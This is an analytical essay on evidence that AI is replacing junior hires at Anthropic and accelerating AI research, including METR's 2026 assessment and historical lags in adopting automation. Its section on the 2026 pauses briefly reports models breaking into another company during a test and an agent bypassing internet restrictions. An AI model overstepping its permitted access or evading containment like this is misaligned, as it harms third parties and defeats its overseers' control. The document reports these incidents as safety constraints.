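To tell whether AI has replaced people, one has to look at whom a laboratory employs. Falling headcount would be the clearest sign, though a growing company could also replace people by hiring fewer than it otherwise would. Anthropic has published evidence on this in the study by Wilmers and colleagues, who include two of the company's economists. They used employment records, data on AI use, surveys and 17 interviews.

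They found that junior employees fell from 21 to 14 percent of staff in technical departments after early 2025, and from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires. But Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and technical departments' share of its staff fell only from 61 to 56 percent, according to the Russian report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Technical staff must therefore have grown about 2.75-fold, and the number of junior technical employees would have grown roughly 1.8-fold despite their smaller share. This is a rough estimate because the figures cover slightly different periods, but it rules out a large cut in the number of junior staff.

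If juniors had kept their old share, there would have been about 50% more of them. That gap doesn't measure how many people AI replaced, because Anthropic filled many technical posts with more experienced people, and companies have other reasons to want experience as they grow. It is also hard to say how many people Anthropic would have employed if Claude could not do this work. Each project would have needed more people, but Anthropic sells Claude, and with a weaker product it would have had less money for hiring.

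The managers' own explanation is the most direct evidence of replacement. According to Mint, about one in three machine-learning managers said in an April 2026 survey that AI had led them to hire fewer people, as did about one in five managers in software engineering. These answers have some of the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's earlier staff survey, but managers probably know how many people they decided not to hire better than they know how much faster AI makes their work. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that the number of junior staff grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude in more complex ways, which also points to replacement.

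The timing suggests that AI may explain only part of the decline in junior hiring. Core technical teams first discussed needing fewer juniors in January 2026, and advertisements for junior posts fell especially sharply after December 2025. If much of the decline came earlier in 2025, AI is a less likely cause of that part. Anthropic did not withhold its agents from some teams for comparison, so the study cannot separate the agents' effect from that of the company's growth. Some outside researchers also distrust the study's framing and the motives behind it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which retells a Guardian article. Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon, and a company that sells AI agents benefits if investors believe that agents can do employees' work.

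AI has probably taken some jobs that Anthropic would have filled with junior staff, including in machine learning. There is no sign in these figures that it has reduced the number of people working on research. Anthropic says it identifies jobs at risk and moves the people in them to other roles. Inc. Russia describes a product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website and chatbot. In the spring the team delegated this writing to AI and began writing prompts and tests for the model instead, and nobody on the team lost a job.

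Data on how staff spend their time is better evidence of delegation than of replacement. According to Inc. Russia, the share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing other agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", rose from 10 to 22 percent. Bot Mutiny gives the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, which would be a much larger change, because people also do a good deal of work outside these sessions. Technical staff without management duties spent 16 percent more time in meetings than a year before. Employees said strategy had grown from a fifth of their time to 90 percent of the job. If that were literally true at a laboratory, it would have delegated nearly all of the execution of its research, but it might still employ all its researchers.

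## When has AI made AI progress faster?

A laboratory could delegate nearly all the execution of its research to AI and still take as long as ever to produce a better model. Showing that AI has made progress faster requires choosing a measure of progress, comparing its recent growth rate with an earlier one, and giving reasons to think that AI caused the difference. Suppose a laboratory's models gained 10 points on a benchmark index last year and 20 this year. The pace has doubled on that index, but it may not have doubled on other measures. Last year may also have been unusually slow, or the laboratory may have hired an exceptional team.

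### Which measure of progress?

On an index such as the ECI, "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. That comparison is fair only if a point represents about as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down. One way to check is to relate points to something more concrete. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam cited a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task a model completes with 80 percent success doubles with every five points on the ECI. By that rule, a gain of 15 points in a year makes the tasks eight times as long, and 30 points makes them 64 times as long.

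Time horizons can also serve as the measure. Their exact values are uncertain, but an effect-based claim needs only their growth rate, which is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. A systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. New models are also becoming too capable for the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model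 capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what researchers work on, but estimates of it are very noisy. They usually depend on extrapolating from smaller training runs, and they vary with model size and the performance target because some improvements help large models more than small ones. Suppose analysts can say only that methods become between two and five times as efficient each year. Efficiency would then double once a year at the bottom of that range and about 2.3 times a year at the top, so a real doubling of the pace could go unnoticed.

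The number of months between model generations is hard to use as a measure of progress because each company decides what to call a generation. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If each is a new generation, one arrived every month or two. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, the anonymous writer dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models on METR's chart, and infers that each is a version of the same underlying model as the public model it matches. The scores in each pair differ by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

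### Faster than when?

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of measure. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, so the exponential growth rate had a little more than doubled. It suggests reinforcement learning as the explanation. In this kind of training, a model learns from whether its own attempts at tasks succeed or fail. Laboratories could increase the computing power for it very quickly while it was a small part of their spending. Once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total, so the post predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

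Measured against a baseline from before 2024, then, the pace had already doubled by January 2026, possibly without any contribution from AI researchers. Reasoning models raise the same problem. Epoch AI found that they brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves also fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. A baseline that covers both kinds of model will mix a slower trend with a faster one.

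A measure that covers several companies can also accelerate when none of them does. Todd gives an example from the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The best score on a benchmark can accelerate in a similar way. If a faster-improving company overtakes the leader, the top score starts to rise at that company's pace, even though neither company has changed speed.

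### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. In August, Anthropic had reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold in its safety policy for doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic then invited METR to examine that claim, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

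METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on headcount and AI use. METR's own summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also lists data on each stage of training and the computing power it used. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for future models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

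METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main public evidence is a chart of AECI scores over time. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay reads the recent trend on the chart as about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier trend at about 15.

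A confidence interval of this kind allows for noise in the data but takes the method of analysis for granted. Bot Mutiny and Lorica both report that the estimate varied more widely when METR made other reasonable choices, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers:

| Estimate | How much faster | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI growth of Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95 percent interval) |
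| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | none given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | none given |
| METR's overall judgment, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |

METR suggests two possible reasons for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the old trend was steeper and 1.9 is too high. The other possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Other companies' scores in the earlier period would then have overstated how good their models were, which would make Anthropic's later lead look smaller than it was, and 1.4 would be too low.

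The overall judgment of "about twice" draws on the confidential evidence as well as the chart. METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing training compute. But most of those who worked on the assessment came to believe in the doubling, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some disagreement remained.

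### How much of the acceleration was due to AI?

METR was confident that training compute did not cause the models to start improving faster. Anthropic used more and more computing power, but this growth did not speed up.

The remaining inputs include staff, experiment compute and data. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

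Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. This is a good argument against a single breakthrough, whose benefits should run out. It is weaker against hiring, because a company that keeps expanding faster than it used to might also keep improving its models faster, and Anthropic's staff tripled in a year.

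The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause at first. The scores began to rise faster around October 2025, but by Anthropic's count, Claude still led less than 1 percent of the company's research in February 2026. Before then, AI must have contributed almost entirely by assisting researchers. METR likewise thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

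Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest a large effect by the autumn. They estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. The interviews were more useful because researchers could explain where AI did and did not help them, though METR found these accounts hard to interpret too.

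Putting all this together, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. This is easy to misread as a claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Suppose Anthropic's earlier pace was 1 and its current pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the progress multiplier is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. More generally, if the pace is *a* times what it was and AI accounts for a fraction *s* of the increase, then:

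progress multiplier = *a* / [*a* − *s*(*a* − 1)]

Over METR's range of plausible values, this gives quite different results:

| Current pace compared with earlier pace | Multiplier if AI caused half the increase | Multiplier if AI caused 80 percent | Multiplier if AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

The formula assumes that AI did not speed up Anthropic's research during the baseline period. If AI had already sped it up by 10 percent, the figure in the centre of the table would be 1.8 instead of 1.67. These multipliers describe overall progress, so AI's effect on algorithmic progress alone was probably larger.

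### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure because the public report omits much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they could show, without relying on benchmark scores, whether Anthropic's methods had improved faster.

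Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious reason, though he acknowledged that the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position.

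At least one redaction removes a rival explanation. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher whose preferred interpretation of the evidence appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Outsiders can't tell whether this factor is minor or a good reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but the non-public evidence does not seem conclusive. METR disclosed that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together.

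METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter. METR still published findings that were awkward for the company. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

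### Too high or too low?

METR gives several reasons why its estimate may be too high. The AECI covers tasks whose results a program or another model can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, so models may be improving faster on them than on vague or messy work. If so, a doubling on the AECI might correspond to a much smaller improvement in how well models can help a scientist with a half-formed idea.

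Another reason is that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. The result depends heavily on that earlier pace. A recent pace of 29 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15, but only 1.45 times an earlier pace of 20. METR may also have underestimated how much hiring and other causes unrelated to AI contributed. That would reduce AI's share of the acceleration, but not the acceleration itself.

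The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and a trend fitted to a whole year would partly hide this. If the pace had climbed steadily from 1 to 3 over the year, for example, the average would be 2 even though the company ended the year at 3. dprkay suspects a similar but smaller rise, with an acceleration of about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and 2 times only recently. METR adds that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that progress may speed up again as AI takes on more research tasks. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

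Most of the reasons for a lower figure concern the baseline and the kind of task, and would apply even if METR had analysed its data perfectly. The reasons for a higher figure depend more on the last few months, which offer few models and little public evidence. A modest acceleration on well-specified tasks therefore seems well supported, but the exact doubling and AI's share of it are much less certain.

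### Do the public models show an acceleration?

METR's case rests partly on models that the public has never used. Based on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of this argument but calls it "a valid claim".

A one-time jump can look like an acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 15. The index rises 30 points that year, then 15 again the next. Telling a jump from a change of pace requires results from later models.

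Some of this later evidence comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out a single jump.

dprkay agrees that there was more than a jump, but thinks there probably was one. Redrawing METR's chart with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, the writer found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. If the steeper trend starts ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, the figure is 1.69. This is a quick analysis of a small number of noisy scores, and METR's finding about training compute may count against a jump. Still, it shows that one can accept the unreleased models as evidence of acceleration without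 accepting a full doubling.

Comparisons with unreleased models also have to use consistent dates. If someone dated the older models by their release and the newest one by the end of its training two months earlier, fourteen months of progress would appear to have taken twelve. Steady progress would then look about 17 percent faster than it was.

Besides his doubts about a jump, Naam thinks that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the leaders. A laboratory that is behind can learn from what has already worked elsewhere, so it may speed up without moving the frontier any faster. The unreleased models show that Anthropic kept improving quickly after it had caught up, but METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is what one would expect if catching up explained some of the earlier change.

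Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. From figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the length of tasks that models could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

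This objection applies to the unreleased models too, because METR also judged them by benchmarks. But a gap between benchmarks and real work is, by itself, weak evidence about whether progress has sped up. Models could succeed only at short tasks while the length of those tasks grew faster every year. Growth that falls short of a forecast may still be faster than the previous year's. Researchers may also give better models harder or vaguer work, so that the success rate stays flat while the models improve.

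Naam's figures also come from other companies, so they cannot rule out an acceleration in Anthropic's research. A comparable monthly series from Anthropic would be a better test, especially if it began before October 2025 and tracked the same kinds of task throughout. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude's performance on Anthropic's own research began to improve faster when its benchmark scores did.

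## How long does it take for feasible automation to be adopted?

Firms often keep paying people to do work that a machine could do. Economists have long studied this delay between capability and deployment, mostly in factories and offices, and in some industries it lasted decades. If AI laboratories were equally slow to adopt automation, their researchers could still work much as before for years after a system passed every capability test.

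### Exposed tasks and tasks worth automating

Studies of automation usually begin with *exposure*, which is whether a machine could do all or part of a job, regardless of whether anyone would pay for it. The best-known figure comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using data on how much each job depends on skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. The model put 47 percent of employment in the United States at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, although people often cite the figure as a forecast of job losses.

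Later studies looked at tasks instead of whole occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a task takes. They found that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. A person still does the task when a tool halves the time it takes, so this measure includes a good deal of assistance as well as automation.

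Neither study estimated the cost of automation. Svanberg, Li and colleagues did so for visual tasks in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). For each task, they estimated how accurate a computer-vision system would have to be and what it would cost to build and run, then compared this cost with the wages it would save. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the wages that firms paid for exposed vision tasks.

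One of their examples is a small bakery whose five bakers check by eye that their ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera system could do this, but the checks take up about 6 percent of the bakers' work, so the bakery would save only around $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A supplier that sold the same system to a thousand bakeries could spread the cost across them.

The cost also depends on how many different judgments a system has to make, which *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates for more than 420 tasks. One system might need to carry out 20 checks, each with two possible answers. Another, built to help zoologists identify animals, makes one kind of judgment but has to tell 500 species apart. ChatGPT produced the first estimates of these numbers, so they are probably rough.

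One language model can do thousands of tasks, which avoids much of the cost of building a system for each. The share of language models' potential work that is worth automating is therefore probably higher than 23 percent. But they make mistakes that someone has to find. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

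Whether a 70 percent success rate is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a worker gives a task to AI, checks what comes back, and does the task herself if the AI has failed. If the task takes her a time *T*, checking takes *c*, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*, she saves time only when:

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T* < *T*, which simplifies to *c* < *pT*

Delegating a 90-minute task to a model with a 70 percent success rate saves time only if checking the result takes less than 63 minutes. Checking a routine letter easily fits within that limit, but finding the flaw in a legal argument or in an analysis of experimental data can take longer. Raising the success rate to 95 percent raises the limit only to about 86 minutes. Where checking is slow, a better model may therefore not make delegation worthwhile until people trust it enough to check less.

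### Forty years of electric factories

The classic example of a long lag is the electrification of factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why measured productivity had grown disappointingly slowly despite rapid advances in microelectronics and communications. He argued that electric power had gone through a similar period.

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. *The Productivity Paradox* puts electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery at less than 5 percent in that year. The share reached about half only around 1920, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first generating stations.

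Much of the delay came from the factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine drove every machine at the same speed through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts, belts and building gained little. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, so it often made sense to wait while the old one was still usable.

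Fast-growing industries had less reason to wait because they needed new factories anyway. David's examples of these industries include the makers of electrical machinery.

### Does diffusion set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will also spread slowly. (Kapoor helped run the shadow evaluations.) Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, divides the process into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. People start using the product and eventually change how they work to make the most of it.

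A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies a similar division to law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor think most generative AI advances so far have been inventions. They expect AI to affect the economy only as fast as it diffuses, and they expect diffusion to be slow because organisations, habits and laws change slowly and people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a high score on a capability test is weak evidence of when the effects will arrive.

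*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. AI may also be able to speed up its own adoption. A coding agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, whereas people had to design the new factories that electric motors needed.

Anthropic, which has an interest in fast adoption, also allows for a lag in its economic model. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* describes a scenario in which AI can do half of all knowledge-work tasks by 2030, most of them autonomously. People still do most knowledge work because businesses don't adopt AI everywhere. Even so, the American economy is 8.3 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Anthropic presents the scenario as an illustration of its assumptions, not a prediction.

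In his July 2026 keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his and Kapoor's framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement creates a discontinuity. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This could be true even if laboratories automated their own research very quickly, because law firms, hospitals and government offices all have to change before AI transforms the economy. AI progress, however, could speed up after only a handful of companies had changed.

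### A survey that seems to measure the lag

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will outperform people. Some respondents give dates for *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others give dates for *full automation of labor*, which arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions describe what machines could do, so the results don't directly estimate how long adoption will take.

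Neither question asks when firms will use the machines. Both definitions, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reproduce, contain the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Yet the answers have always been decades apart. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance:

| When researchers answered | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
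|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2138 in the first row is the year of the survey plus the 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, more than eighteen months before publication. About 10 percent of those invited replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

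Respondents to the 2023 survey were instructed to think of feasibility, which rules out reading the gap as the time firms would need to put capable machines to work. Two sources nonetheless read it that way. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", and ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a press report on the survey, explains the gap by noting that jobs would not all disappear at once.

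Taken literally, the questions about tasks and occupations should have had nearly the same answer. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. Others may have ignored the instruction to say when automation would be feasible and given a date for adoption.

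If many respondents did the last of these, Sarma and colleagues' description would partly fit the answers, though not the question. Nobody knows how many did. Other changes of wording also made a large difference. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the chance of reaching a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which that chance would reach given levels. For machines outperforming people at all tasks, the first method put a 50 percent chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The 56 years in the latest edition are therefore not a usable estimate of the adoption lag.

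AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis, found that people had reported the earlier forecast, for tasks, far more widely than the one for occupations. It combined answers to both questions into a single forecast, which gave a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

The 2023 survey defined feasibility more concretely for narrower tasks. A task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it "in less than a year if they chose to", and respondents were told to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. By this standard, the combined forecast gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years. The survey did not ask whether any laboratory would then use such a system in place of its scientists.

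### Are AI laboratories an exception?

AI laboratories have several advantages over a factory owner in 1900. They build the tool themselves, so a researcher who finds that it fails at part of her work may be able to get the next version trained on that part. Their staff can use a model before its public release. They also already know the work they are automating. A company that sells software to hospitals has to learn what nurses do, but a laboratory that automates research engineering employs hundreds of people who can tell at once whether the result is good. Laboratories are also growing quickly, as were the industries that first built electric factories, so they can organise new teams around AI without breaking up as many old ones.

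AI has spread very fast in these companies by historical standards. Electricity's share of factory power took about twenty years to rise from less than 5 percent to half. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose by more than that in about fifteen months, though changing the tool that writes a program is much easier than replacing a factory building.

Staff at Anthropic also report saving more time with AI than other workers do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how long a task well suited to AI takes them when they use it. Among Anthropic's staff, 59 percent said a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work. This may show that the staff have adopted AI more thoroughly, but they also do more of the work that AI is good at, such as coding. The study is Anthropic's own, and its staff may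 be more inclined to believe in its product.

The figures in Anthropic's index don't show how long the lag between capability and adoption is, because the models were improving over the same period. When Claude began to lead a kind of research task in the summer of 2026, it might have been capable of it for a week or for six months. A laboratory could find out by giving an old model the tasks that its successor now leads. If the model from February could already have led most of August's tasks, then adoption was the main delay. If it fails at them, the laboratory was adopting new abilities almost as soon as they appeared.

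People at AI laboratories may expect a smoother transition than outsiders do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to move gradually from assistant to autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Academics may see less of what the newest models can do, and company researchers may underestimate obstacles their employers have not yet met.

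Some obstacles are larger in a laboratory than elsewhere, such as limited computing power. An agent runs on chips that the laboratory could otherwise use to train a model, test an idea or serve a paying customer. Svanberg and colleagues' comparison of costs with wages applies here too, but the cost is the value of those other uses. When chips are scarce, an agent might therefore be a poor use of them even if it is cheaper than an engineer at the market price of computing.

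Review also takes time, as Anthropic found with Claude's code. Research results can be harder to check than code, and a mistake in a large training run may waste weeks of computing, so a laboratory has good reason to keep a person in charge of decisions that a model could probably make.

Security concerns can also delay adoption. To do a research engineer's job, an agent needs access to the laboratory's code and computing cluster, and sometimes to the internet and the trained models, which are among the company's most valuable assets. A laboratory that cannot yet control what its agents do with this access may have to withhold it, even from an agent that would do the work well.

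### The pauses of 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. On 7 August it paused internal work with GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, wherever that work did not meet the company's strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

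A broader pause followed in September, after another incident. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). "Inference with tool-use" means running a model that can act through other software, which an agent must do to edit code or start an experiment. During the pause, OpenAI's researchers could not delegate such work to the company's best models, although the models were as capable as before. The researchers might still have delegated some of it to weaker models.

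Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company reported that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These measures restricted training and testing but, as described, did not stop staff from delegating ordinary research to the models. The pauses could still delay automation by postponing the next model.

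A pause of a few weeks is much shorter than the decades factories took to electrify, but more pauses may follow. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics cited in Insider.gr's Greek-language *Bloomberg* report on the debate, wrote that safety is becoming a more immediate constraint on the development of the leading models. A laboratory's adoption lag could grow as its models improve, because an agent that is better at navigating unfamiliar computer systems is more useful for research but also harder to contain.

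## Why might heavy use of AI not speed research up at once?

Even after a laboratory has adopted AI, its research can be almost as slow as before. Suppose the researcher who wants to try easier passages first would once have spent two days writing code, five days waiting for the training run and one day interpreting the results. If an agent now writes the code in an hour, AI does nearly all the coding, but the project still takes about six days, down from eight.

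A researcher who saves time by using AI could start more projects, but if her colleagues do the same, each run may wait longer for the chips they share. AI can also save some computing power, for example by catching bugs before they ruin a run, so a shortage of chips need not cancel the whole gain. However, people still have to check the AI agents' work, and when code takes almost no effort to produce, they ask for a lot of code they hardly need.

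### From code to finished software

In software development, much of the gain from AI can disappear between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out an assigned task alone.

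| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

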